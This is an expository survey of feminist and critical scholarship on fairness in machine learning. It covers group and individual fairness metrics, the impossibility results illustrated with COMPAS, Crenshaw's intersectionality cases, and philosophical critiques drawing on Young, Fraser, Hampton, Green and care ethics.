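# Feminist and critical approaches to fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning

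## How machine learning measures fairness, and the feminist ideas brought to it

Fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning is a field of research on how people are affected when institutions such as banks, employers, hospitals and courts use computer predictions to make decisions about them. Researchers study whether a system's benefits and mistakes fall evenly on different social groups, who should answer for the harm it does, and how well outsiders can understand how it works. Most computer scientists treat fairness as a property that can be calculated from a system's outputs. Feminist scholars, together with critical scholars of race, gender and technology, ask about what comes before the calculation: who defined the groups, whose knowledge went into the data, and which social arrangements produced the inequality in that data.

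Klein and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Data Feminism for AI*, describe their feminism as a belief in the equality of all genders, organised action to achieve it, and an intellectual heritage in which Black feminists in the United States have a crucial place. "Critical" comes from critical theory and critical race theory, and refers to the study of how power shapes institutions and ideas, usually by people who want to change them. Critical scholars may use statistics, but finding fault with a formula is not enough to make a computer scientist's work critical in this sense.

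### From past records to decisions

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into categories. To build one for lending, a bank starts with records of its past borrowers. Each record pairs features of the borrower, such as income and credit history, with whether the borrower repaid or defaulted. A learning algorithm searches a family of formulas for the one whose outputs come closest to the recorded outcomes. In the simplest family, the formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, and the algorithm chooses the weights that minimize the total squared error. For a new applicant, the formula gives a score that estimates how often people with those features repay. The bank then chooses a threshold and lends to applicants who score above it.

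The best threshold depends on the relative costs of the two kinds of mistake. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022), the field's standard textbook, shows that a threshold of one half is best only when these costs are equal. In criminal justice they often differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a person who will reoffend costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as wrongly flagging one who will not. At a ratio of 2.6, the policy with the lowest expected cost flags everyone whose estimated risk exceeds about 28%. At a ratio of 15, the cut-off falls to about 6%. Choosing a threshold therefore involves a judgement about whose losses matter, even before anyone compares groups.

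The recorded outcome needs as much care as the threshold. Barocas and colleagues point out that nobody can directly observe who commits crimes, so the makers of criminal risk tools use arrests instead, and the data then reflect the habits of the police as well as the conduct of the people they arrest. Employers who want to predict good employees use managers' reviews, which may reflect the managers' prejudices. Deleting the protected attribute from the records does not help much. Barocas and colleagues note that visiting Pinterest had a slight correlation with being female when they wrote their textbook. One such clue reveals little, but the many clues in a browsing history can together identify gender with high accuracy.

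### Four definitions of fairness

In the definitions below, A is a person's group, Y is the actual outcome (1 if it occurs, 0 if not), R is the score and Ŷ is the decision. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the proportion of people in group a who receive a positive decision.

**Statistical parity** holds when each group receives the positive decision at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Some supporters of statistical parity start from the view that all groups have an equal claim to the good being distributed. A looser version, in which one group's rate must be at least 80% of another's, resembles a rule of thumb in American employment law. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, observe that a firm could choose qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another and still satisfy the criterion, as long as the percentages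 match. They also object that statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor when the outcome is more common in one group.

Their alternative is **equalized odds**, under which true positive rates and false positive rates are the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

Equal opportunity, a relaxed form of equalized odds, keeps only the condition for y = 1, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues showed that a decision maker can meet either criterion without retraining the model, by applying a separate threshold for each group to the existing scores. Equalized odds sometimes requires randomisation as well. A system that satisfies the metric may therefore have to use the protected attribute explicitly.

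Barocas and colleagues record two objections to equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. The first is that when the outcome is more common in one group, the most accurate predictor will generally have unequal error rates, so equalising them can make predictions for some people worse than the data allow. They report the reply that error rates show who bears the system's mistakes, and that publishing them gives the decision maker a reason to collect better data. The second objection is that equalized odds treats the recorded outcome as a measure of what each person merits, and if that record reflects an injustice, equal error rates do not repair it. Barocas and colleagues accept this, but add that it counts against any use of machine learning on such an outcome, with or without a fairness metric.

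**Calibration** concerns what a score means. It holds when, in every group a and at every score r,

P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r

A risk score is calibrated across groups if, for example, 30% of the women and 30% of the men with a score of 30% turn out to have the outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, explain that calibration is appealing because, without it, a judge who sees two defendants with the same score has a reason to treat them differently by race. Predictive parity is a similar measure for yes-or-no decisions, and it holds when a positive prediction is right equally often in each group.

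All of these compare groups. **Individual fairness**, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compares people. Let d(x, y) measure how different two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let M(x) and M(y) be the probabilities with which the system assigns each of them the possible outcomes. The system is fair if

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. If two loan applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of approval may differ by at most ten percentage points. Everything then depends on d. Dwork and colleagues expected that a regulator would typically impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it, and they wanted it public and open to revision. They called its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. Who has the authority to declare two people alike is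 a political matter, and the mathematics begins only after someone has settled it.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a tool has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people, so it satisfies equalized odds. Half the people in the first group have the outcome it predicts, as do a fifth of those in the second.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
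| People with the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correct positive predictions | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong positive predictions | 100 | 160 |
| All positive predictions | 500 | 320 |
| Share of positive predictions that are right | 80% | 50% |

A positive prediction is right 80% of the time in Group 1 and 50% in Group 2, so predictive parity fails. Statistical parity also fails, because the tool gives a positive prediction to 50% of one group and 32% of the other.

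No cleverer tool would escape the problem. Chouldechova derived the reason from one identity. Let p be the base rate (the proportion of a group with the outcome), FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV the share of positive predictions that are right. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting positive predictions. Correct ones make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the group and wrong ones a share (1 − p)FPR, and the ratio of wrong to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV by definition. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they cannot also have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. To raise PPV in Group 2 to 80% while still identifying 80% of the people with the outcome, the tool would need a false positive rate of 5% in that group. People without the outcome would then be four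 times as likely to get a positive prediction in Group 1 as in Group 2.

Chouldechova was writing about an ongoing dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups. Each side had measured a real property of the ratings. Among the 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whose records Chouldechova analysed, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones. With those rates, and with PPV and FNR equal for both groups, the identity gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

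Kleinberg and colleagues proved a companion result for scores. They combined calibration with two balance conditions, which require that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups, and that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. To see why, let u be the average score among people in a group who have the outcome, and v the average among those who do not. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, p, so p = pu + (1 − p)v, or p(1 − u) = (1 − p)v. The balance conditions require u and v to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof applies equally to a judge who estimates risk by intuition.

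These theorems concern exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) studied what changes if people tolerate a gap of a few percentage points. They found a simple formula for false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. With base rates 20 points apart and a tolerance of 5 points on each measure, about three-quarters of all combinations of the two error rates are acceptable. With no tolerance, the share falls to zero. Replacing accuracy with PPV made the algebra intractable, so they counted solutions by computer and again found many at a 5-point tolerance when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

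Bell and colleagues' tests on five real datasets gave more mixed results. Many tasks had solutions over a wide range, but there was none for Ukrainian pupils' results in German, where the base rates of rural and urban pupils were 18 points apart, or for results in Ukrainian, where girls and boys differed by only 6. The tests also checked only whether an acceptable selection of people exists in the data, not whether a learning algorithm could find it from the features available. The work weakens the common reading of the theorems, that one must always pick a single metric and abandon the rest, but it does not remove the conflict when base rates are far apart.

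All of these results assume a gap in base rates, whatever its cause. In the COMPAS data, the gap is in what the justice system recorded, so it is partly a product of policing. The people who defined the metrics had already conceded much of what critics would say about them. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Barocas and colleagues write that none of the group criteria is enough to support a conclusive claim of fairness.

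### Intersectionality

In the notation above, A can represent several attributes at once, with one value for "Black woman" and another for "white man". Barocas and colleagues mention this approach and add that it does not address intersectionality. The distinction goes back to a law article, Crenshaw's *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), which examined how American courts had handled discrimination claims by Black women, beginning with *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*.

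Five Black women had sued General Motors over its seniority system, under which the last workers hired were the first laid off. According to Crenshaw, the company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a recession. The trial court found no sex discrimination, because the company had employed white women for years before 1964. It recommended merging the race claim with another lawsuit. It refused to consider race and sex together, reasoning that this would create a "super-remedy" that the law's drafters had not intended.

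The Eighth Circuit's appeal decision, *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977), gives a slightly different and more detailed history. Before 1970 the St. Louis plant employed one Black woman, a janitor. By late 1973, 155 of its roughly 8,500 employees were Black women, in a metropolitan area where Black women were nearly 22% of the population. The layoffs of January 1974 affected everyone hired after May 1968, including every Black woman in production. The appeal judges did not fully accept the trial court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court decisions, they upheld part of its result on other grounds and reversed the rest.

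The trial court's error can easily be restated in terms of fairness metrics. The plant employed white women and, as Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, Black men. A company that shuts out Black women can still look acceptable in a comparison by sex alone or by race alone. Computer scientists have since built metrics that expose this by checking the subgroup.

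Crenshaw argued that Black women could lose in court when judges treated them as a distinct group, as well as when judges ignored how they differed from other women. The first happened in *Moore v. Hughes Helicopter*. Because the plaintiff had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the judges doubted that she could represent white women and refused to let her sue on behalf of all female employees. She then had to prove her case with figures for Black women alone, who held between 0 and 2.2% of first-level supervisory posts. These numbers were too small to show anything.

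Crenshaw traced both errors to the assumption that discrimination disturbs an otherwise fair process along one line, either race or sex. Women who can most easily show that they would have succeeded "but for" their sex have no other disadvantage, so they are usually white. Crenshaw compared this to a basement where people stand on one another's shoulders, with those who have the most disadvantages at the bottom, and a hatch in the ceiling opens only for those at the top. She also compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where an injury may come from one direction or several at once, and the skid marks do not always show which driver caused it.

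Three cases are too few to show how courts behave in general, and Crenshaw acknowledged that other courts had ruled that the law protects Black women. *Intersectionality and Title VII* (2015) cites broader evidence from the legal scholar Minna Kotkin. In her sample of summary judgments, employers won 96% of cases with multiple claims, compared with 73% of employment discrimination cases in general. This is consistent with Crenshaw's thesis but does not prove it, because plaintiffs may add claims when their case is weak.

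The idea of intersectionality predates the term. Mirsch and colleagues trace it to Black women's grassroots organising, and complain that scholars now use Crenshaw's name as a label detached from that history. A year after Crenshaw's article, the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins published *Black Feminist Thought*, which introduced the term "matrix of domination" for the way systems such as racism, sexism and class inequality fit together in a society. Collins's later work, some of it with Sirma Bilge, distinguishes four domains in which power operates: structural (laws and policies), disciplinary (bureaucratic routines), cultural (prevailing stories and images) and interpersonal (everyday dealings). The General Motors case shows why intersectionality is more than a list of subgroups. State law barred women from working more than nine hours a day, and the company set height and weight limits.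 The union contract tied job security to length of service, which carried the earlier exclusions forward into 1974 without naming any group.

### Situated knowledge, standpoint and strong objectivity

Feminist philosophers and historians of science have examined how a researcher's position shapes what they know. In her 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges*, Donna Haraway criticised the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere in particular. She argued that what observers see and miss depends on their bodies, their instruments and their place in society. She also rejected relativism, the view that all perspectives are equally good, because it too avoids answering for any particular position. For Haraway, objectivity comes from admitting that one's view is partial and taking responsibility for it. Klumbytė, Piehl and Draude (2023) apply this idea to computing in *Feminist epistemology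 for machine learning systems design*, arguing that designers should ground what they know in its technological, social and political context.

Standpoint theory adds that some social positions are more useful than others for understanding society. Nancy Hartsock, who adapted the idea from Marx in the early 1980s, held that people disadvantaged by a social arrangement have reason to notice how it works, while those who benefit can ignore it. Collins described Black women who worked as servants in white households as "outsiders within", close enough to see a family's habits and with no stake in flattering them. In machine learning, for example, a court may want a model that predicts which defendants will fail to appear. Someone who starts from defendants' lives will ask why people miss hearings, and may learn that they could not leave work or find child care. Barocas and colleagues suggest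 that help with transport and child care might be the better intervention, an option that improving the model's accuracy would not have revealed.

Sandra Harding argued that researchers should examine their own position and assumptions as part of the evidence, as rigorously as they examine the people they study. She called this strong objectivity. She thought it necessary because replication and peer review are good at removing biases that differ between researchers, but do not catch an assumption that the whole profession shares. For example, if every team that builds a crime model uses arrests as its outcome, comparing their models will not reveal that arrests are a flawed measure of crime.

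Critics have pressed two objections to standpoint theory. The first is that speaking of a women's standpoint is essentialist, because it seems to presuppose that women share an experience. Some of the strongest support for this objection comes from Crenshaw's article, which quotes a feminist generalisation that people learn to see men as powerful and women as passive, and argues that this does not describe how American society views Black men or Black women. The second objection concerns whose standpoint counts. Helen Longino argued in 1993 that, because women occupy many social positions, one would need a theory of society to say which position gives the better view. On standpoint theory's own terms, she argued, justifying that theory of society would already require a privileged standpoint.

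Defenders have answered by narrowing the claim. Collins replied in 1997 that a standpoint belongs to groups with a shared history under a particular system of power, not to individuals by virtue of a common nature. Hartsock had insisted from the start that people achieve a standpoint through political struggle and analysis, and do not get one automatically from their identity. Harding asked researchers to begin their questions from marginalised lives, which anyone can do, without assuming that marginalised people's beliefs are correct. Alison Wylie went furthest in a 2003 essay, where she proposed that standpoint theorists give up both essentialism and automatic privilege, and argued that social position sometimes gives people better evidence on some subjects.

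This reply answers the charge of essentialism and greatly weakens Longino's charge of circularity. But if the advantage exists only sometimes, a standpoint theorist has to show, case by case, that people in a given position noticed something others had missed. The theory becomes a hypothesis that audits and participatory projects can support or fail to support. This version is more modest than some early ones and more useful for machine learning.

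Feminists have no single position on whether a fairness metric is worth computing, and they disagree on other questions too. Haraway was sympathetic to standpoint theory but warned against romanticising the view from below, which is no more innocent than any other. Crenshaw accused white feminists of speaking for all women while ignoring how race privileged them. Some scholars use intersectionality to describe inequality, while others think that describing it without political action betrays the concept's origins. Klein and D'Ignazio acknowledge that other theorists begin their accounts of power with capitalism or colonialism.

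### From *Artificial Knowing* to FAccT

Feminist criticism of AI is older than the fairness metrics. Alison Adam's *Artificial Knowing*, published in 1998, applied feminist theories of knowledge to the symbolic AI of the time, in which programmers wrote down facts and rules by hand. Adam argued that the builders of Cyc, a project to encode the common sense that everybody supposedly has, had written down what people like themselves believed and presented it as universal. She also criticized Soar, a general model of human problem solving that grew out of experiments on a small number of college students, apparently all young men. She objected that such systems reduced knowledge to statements and left out the practical skill involved in caring for a child or running a household. Learning from data has since replaced hand-written rules, so the details of her criticism are dated, but her central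 complaint, that one group's knowledge was treated as everyone's, applies at least as well to datasets.

The research community that now debates fairness developed separately, among computer scientists and a few lawyers. Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt organised a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning at a large AI conference in 2014, and it became an annual event. A stand-alone conference called FAT* followed in New York in 2018. It later became part of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, and has been called FAccT since 2021.

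Feminist and critical work was present from the first conference, where Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face analysis software. In 2020 Alex Hanna and colleagues used critical race theory to examine how the field defines racial groups. Klein and D'Ignazio trace the explicit use of Black feminism and feminist epistemology as frameworks to two 2021 papers, one by Leila Marie Hampton and the other by Leif Hancox-Li and Elizabeth Kumar. They also judge that such work has remained a small minority at the conference. They cite a 2022 review by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, which found that the conference's ethics research needed closer attention to concrete uses, people's experiences and historical differences in power.

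## Philosophical arguments about justice

Political philosophers have tried to explain how a system can satisfy a fairness metric and still be unjust. Feminist explanations mostly start from the work of Iris Marion Young, an American philosopher who criticised theories of justice about 25 years before computer scientists defined equalized odds.

### Young on distribution and structural injustice

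In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young argued that modern theorists of justice mostly ask how a society should divide goods such as income and jobs, and take for granted the institutions that produce and allocate those goods. In one of her examples, residents of a rural Massachusetts town organised against a plan for a large hazardous waste plant. They objected mainly that state law gave them no right to refuse it, which is a complaint about who makes decisions. Young also objected to treating power, rights and self-respect as goods. Unlike money, which a government can hand out, power is a relationship between people and lasts only as long as they keep acting in certain ways.

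Defenders of distributive theories reply that this description fits only the crudest versions. John Rawls, the most influential distributive theorist, took society's main institutions as his subject and counted the social bases of self-respect among the things a just society distributes. The reply is partly convincing, and Young never denied that shares of income matter. But it is a weaker defense of the fairness metrics, which do compare shares of loans, prison releases or mistakes.

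Young's idea of structural injustice, set out in *Responsibility for Justice* (published posthumously in 2011), is the one that writers on algorithms use most. Structural injustice exists when social processes put large groups of people under constant threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities, while giving others a wide range of opportunities. In Young's main example, as Lin and Chen (2022) retell it in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, a woman called Sandy becomes homeless because rents are high, landlords want a deposit, and she needs a home that suits her children and is within reach of her job. No landlord has mistreated her and no law bars her from renting. Each price and rule may look acceptable on its own, but together they expose people in Sandy's position to homelessness.

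The philosopher Maeve McKeown added a distinction about power in 2021. A structural injustice is avoidable if governments or companies could end it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. McKeown counts homelessness as avoidable. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) also applies the label "avoidable" to injustices in AI benchmarking, the standardised testing developers use to compare their models. The distinction matters for algorithms because someone may have the power to change an injustice even when no single party is to blame for it.

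### Why equal statistics are not enough

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, brought Young's criticism to machine learning. Kasirzadeh argues that most fairness metrics rest on ideals of distributive justice and therefore leave structural injustice out, and illustrates this with the case of a loan applicant called Mandy. The argument that Kasirzadeh shares with other critics has four steps:

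1. A fairness metric is a calculation from a few variables: people's groups, the recorded outcomes, the system's predictions or decisions, and sometimes other features of the people.
2. Whether an institution treats people justly also depends on other matters, including how the groups came to differ, who set the rules, and what a decision does to the person who receives it.
3. Two institutions can have identical figures for all the variables in a metric and differ in those other matters.
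4. An institution can therefore satisfy the metric and still treat people unjustly.

Critics and defenders of fairness metrics disagree about whether fairness depends on anything beyond what goes into the formulas. They agree on what the formulas include, and it is easy to imagine two institutions whose figures match but which differ in other ways. A defender can say that fairness is a narrower virtue than justice, as a referee can be fair in a league where one club has all the money. Even if fairness does depend on something more, it does not follow that metrics are useless or harmful, as some critics suggest, since that depends on what organisations do with them.

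Lin and Chen defend the second step with examples from each stage of developing medical AI. Money influences the choice of which disease to work on, before anyone collects data. In the United States, cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anaemia, which is about as severe and mostly affects Black people. Most of the American medical data used to train AI comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. Even if developers overcame these problems, a cancer tool that was equally accurate for every group could still widen the gap in care. Rich hospitals could more easily afford it, and their doctors would use it as a second opinion, while hospitals short of doctors might have to rely on it for the diagnosis itself.

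*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) similarly argues that software in schools can reproduce an unjust status quo even if it works equally well for all groups of pupils.

Lin and Chen then redefine AI bias as occurring when AI systems interact with other social factors to worsen existing inequalities, so that some groups face more undeserved burdens and others gain unearned benefits. This definition fits Young's view of injustice as structural, but it is difficult to apply. An auditor would need to know how unequal things would have been without the system, which is much harder to establish than an error rate. Taken literally, the definition also excludes a system that leaves an inequality unchanged, although Lin and Chen elsewhere treat reproducing an unjust structure as a failure of fairness.

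### A refused loan

Errors can harm some people more than others even when a system's error rates are equal across groups. Hoffmann (2019), in *Where fairness fails*, observes that a better-off person is more likely to have the time or resources to contest a wrong decision.

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from two groups of 1,000 people each. In each group, 800 people would repay, and the bank's model approves 720 of them, along with 40 of the 200 who would default. The true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 20% in both groups, so the model satisfies equalized odds. Because the groups also have the same repayment rate, the model satisfies statistical parity and predictive parity too, and the impossibility results do not apply.

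The model wrongly refuses 80 people in each group. Most people in Group 1 have savings or relatives who can lend to them, and a refusal costs them $200 on average in extra interest. Many people in Group 2 wanted the money to replace the car they drive to work. They lose shifts, and some lose their jobs, at an average cost of $3,000. Members of Group 1 also have more time to appeal.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
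|---|---|---|
| People wrongly refused | 80 | 80 |
| Refusals reversed on appeal | 40 | 5 |
| Refusals that stand | 40 | 75 |
| Average cost of each | $200 | $3,000 |
| Total cost | $8,000 | $225,000 |

The total harm is 28 times as great in Group 2, although the model passes every group test.

A defender of metrics can answer that the bank should include the cost in the formula, which is mathematically possible. Leaving appeals aside, each creditworthy applicant in Group 1 faces a 10% chance of losing $200, an expected loss of $20. To bring the expected loss in Group 2 down to $20, the bank would have to cut its rate of wrongful refusals there from 10% to about 0.7%. That would require a much lower threshold for Group 2, so the bank would lend to many more people who then default, which harms them too. The bank might do better to have staff re-examine every refusal without waiting for an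 appeal, or to give refused applicants a small emergency grant. Both options reduce the cost of a mistake, but someone choosing only between thresholds would not think of them.

The injustice in this example can be measured. The model's developers would miss it only because their data don't cover what happens after the bank's decision. The example therefore supports Hoffmann's criticism of what the field measures, but gives no reason to stop measuring.

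### Wrongdoers, single axes and recognition

Hoffmann argues more broadly that researchers on algorithmic fairness have copied the weaknesses of American antidiscrimination law, including its search for a culprit. The legal scholar Alan Freeman complained in 1978 that courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of particular people and ignored the social conditions around it. In Hoffmann's view, engineers do the same when they look for bad data, a bad algorithm or a design team's blind spots. They talk of bias that "sneaks in", as though it came from outside the organisation.

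Looking for a specific cause is often worthwhile, though. Lin and Chen describe a widely used American algorithm that gave Black patients lower scores for health needs than white patients, largely because its designers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for illness, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients. Someone could identify the designers' choice and change it. Hoffmann's objection is strongest against people who make such a repair and consider the matter closed, because the repair does not explain why hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients.

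Hoffmann also criticises researchers for examining race and sex separately, as the courts did in Crenshaw's cases. She says that testing every combination of attributes is an improvement, but that it still takes the categories as given, without examining how institutions create and rank them. She adds that because the tests are designed to find disadvantage, they draw attention away from whoever benefits.

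Hoffmann's remaining objection is that antidiscrimination law and fairness research both concentrate on rights, opportunities and resources. Safiya Noble, an information scholar, found that Google searches for "black girls" returned degrading results. Nobody lost a loan or a job through the search itself, and Hoffmann argues that compensation would not repair an attack on a person's dignity.

In a 1995 essay, the philosopher Nancy Fraser distinguished economic injustices, such as exploitation and poverty, from cultural ones, such as disrespect and invisibility. Economic injustice calls for redistribution, and cultural injustice for recognition, which means treating people as full and equal members of society. Most groups that suffer one also suffer the other, and Fraser thought the remedies could conflict, because recognition usually affirms what is distinctive about a group, while economic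 equality may remove the conditions that set it apart. She also distinguished affirmative remedies, which correct unfair results but leave their causes alone, from transformative ones, which change the causes. Welfare payments, for example, are an affirmative remedy that reduces poverty, but the state has to keep making them, and the public may come to see the recipients as scroungers.

Sarah Myers West's 2020 essay "Redistribution and Rekognition" borrows Fraser's pair of terms, and its title puns on the name of Amazon's face recognition software. West argues that classifying people is itself an exercise of power, and that work on fairness has not adequately addressed this. The makers of software that sorts faces into male and female can equalise its errors across skin colours, which is a kind of redistribution. But the software would still label people without asking them, and it would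 have no label for anyone who is neither. Lin and Chen give a simpler case of failed recognition, a comprehensive health-tracking app that left out menstruation. Error rates would not reveal the omission, because the app made no prediction that could be wrong.

In a 1997 reply to Fraser, Young argued that Fraser had split culture from economics too sharply and had exaggerated the conflict between remedies, since movements often seek respect as a means to economic justice. Cases involving algorithms give some support to both. The search results Noble described were degrading whatever their economic effects, which supports Fraser's distinction. But a company that records someone's gender wrongly may also refuse that person a service, so the same database entry can cause both disrespect and material loss, which supports Young.

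### Equal shares of a harm

Hampton (2021), in *Black Feminist Musings on Algorithmic Oppression*, doubts that the study of algorithmic fairness can be redeemed. Hampton takes the phrase "algorithmic oppression" from Noble and prefers it to "bias", which makes the harm sound accidental. Her central argument is a thought experiment in which the police use an algorithm to target white men on a massive scale, and an analyst shows that it hurts them disproportionately. The police could make the algorithm "fair" by targeting people of colour at the same rate. Hampton does not want the police to target anyone.

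Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative injustice, in which one person gets less than another without good reason, from non-comparative injustice, in which a person gets less than they are due regardless of how others are treated. In *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, Fazelpour and Lipton (2020) illustrate the second kind with a judge who denies parole to every defendant without considering the details of any case. The judge wrongs every defendant but treats all groups alike, so a comparison between groups cannot detect the injustice.

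Hampton also describes a double bind between being invisible and being too visible. Face analysis software that fails on Black women misgenders them and can exclude them. Fixing the software counts as progress if accuracy is the only measure, but it also gives the police a better tool for identifying Black people.

These arguments are strongest for policing and autonomous weapons, Hampton's main examples, where systems subject people to things that many think nobody should suffer. They apply less easily to loans and medical care, because people want these and a group can be wrongly denied its share. Hampton does not reject all such technology, and she praises a device from five women engineers in Uganda that estimates whether a woman has bacterial vaginosis and directs her to the nearest treatment.

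Hampton differs from Young on intention. Young described harms that arise when ordinary people follow accepted rules. Hampton holds that the groups who benefit from oppression build and maintain it, although she adds that intentions matter less than results. McKeown's categories allow for both views, but showing which one applies to a given system takes more evidence than an unequal outcome.

### Formal and substantive fairness

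*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) draws on a legal distinction between formal and substantive equality. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same rule, based on their characteristics at the time of the decision. A college that admits the applicants with the best marks meets this standard, even if some applicants went to far worse schools than others. Substantive equality also addresses the inequalities surrounding the decision. Green argues that computer scientists have built formal equality into their methods by examining only the inputs and outputs of a single decision.

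Green tests the formal idea of fairness in its strongest case, a tool that predicts reoffending perfectly. If the records were correct, such a tool would rate 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Broward County data discussed earlier as high risk. It would make no errors, so it would satisfy both equalized odds and calibration. If judges detained everyone rated high risk, they would still jail a larger share of Black defendants. Green accepts that part of the gap in recorded crime reflects a real gap in offending, and attributes that real gap to past and present discrimination. Detaining people based on the tool's ratings would, in effect, punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

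Defenders of formal methods respond that algorithms "let us precisely quantify tradeoffs among society's different goals", a line Green quotes from a 2019 article by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Green replies that the analysis is precise but considers too few options. An analyst who assumes that a judge can only detain or release a defendant will find a painful trade-off between the two and have no reason to look for alternatives.

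Green proposes two further reforms. The first, which he calls the relational response, reduces the inequality that feeds into the decision, for example by improving access to education and housing, which can reduce crime. The second, the structural response, reduces the harm caused by a bad rating. A court could detain fewer people, or respond to high risk with practical support. Algorithms may help with either response. Several American states already use them to clear old criminal records faster.

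The title of Green's article slightly overstates what he achieves, because the theorem remains true. If the relational response succeeded completely, base rates would be equal and the metrics would no longer conflict. The structural response leaves the conflict in place and lowers the stakes. Neither settles how a judge should treat a defendant today. Green replies partly with evidence. He cites several places that stopped seeking detention for people arrested for minor and non-violent offences, with no rise in reoffending, and a study in which detention lowered crime at first but raised it later, with no net effect. If those results hold elsewhere, judges can release more people with little loss of safety, but otherwise the trade-off returns. Green also thinks the formal metrics are appropriate where a decision neither reflects a social hierarchy nor makes one worse.

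### Starting from an unjust world

Fazelpour and Lipton reach similar conclusions from the dispute between ideal and non-ideal theories of justice. Ideal theorists describe a perfectly just society and then measure how far the real one falls short. Non-ideal theorists start with an actual complaint, look for its causes, and work out who should address it. Fazelpour and Lipton argue that most work on algorithmic fairness is ideal theory on a small scale. A researcher imagines a fair world in which the groups are equal in some respect, writes a formula for the distance from it, and adjusts the algorithm to reduce that distance.

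Closing a gap between groups can be a mistake when similar gaps have different causes. In American universities, Asian and Black students are both admitted at different rates from white students, and either difference violates statistical parity. Black students' lower rate stems from a long history of exclusion, whereas Asian students have a higher rate despite discrimination against them. A formula that ignores which group is affected would call for the same correction in both cases.

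Fazelpour and Lipton also describe an experiment on graduate admissions in computer science by Lipton and two other colleagues. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates and could not use an applicant's sex. It met this parity metric by favouring people who looked statistically like women, such as applicants in human-computer interaction, and marking down those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. Women who applied in machine learning therefore lost out under a rule meant to help women, and future applicants had a reason to avoid the fields where women were rarest.

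People may correctly diagnose an unfairness and still not know what to do about it. If schools discriminate and employers then hire on qualifications, hiring will be unequal, but the disparity alone does not show how much employers should do to repair it. Fazelpour and Lipton reinterpret the impossibility results in a similar way. A decision maker controls only its own predictions, while the groups, their features and the recorded outcomes result from the actions of many others, so it is unsurprising that one organisation cannot remove every disparity by changing its predictions.

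Fazelpour and Lipton accept the objection that nobody can recognise an injustice without some idea of what justice would look like. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who treats ideals as hypotheses about what would solve a problem. On this view, parity in admissions is something to try, and to abandon if it makes matters worse. They also accept that metrics are useful for finding disparities that deserve investigation, but they object to using a metric to certify that a system is fair. Their example is Pymetrics, a hiring platform that described its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias" after applying one parity test.

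### Care and relational ethics

The ethics of care starts from people's dependence on one another, whereas the critics above all look for principles by which to judge institutions. Care ethics grew out of *In a Different Voice* (1982), in which the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that her colleagues had wrongly treated a concern for relationships as a sign of moral immaturity. Joanne Gray and Alice Witt applied it to machine learning in a 2021 article on a feminist data ethics of care. They ask practitioners to examine their positionality, consider the people affected at every stage of a project, and share the responsibility for this work fairly.

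Abeba Birhane's relational ethics, also from 2021, draws on Afro-feminist thought and on ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person becomes a person through others. Birhane objects to treating people as separate sets of features whose behaviour a model can capture and predict. She wants researchers to start with the people a system harms most and to put understanding before prediction. A bank that followed this advice would find out why borrowers in Group 2 default before building a model to predict which of them will.

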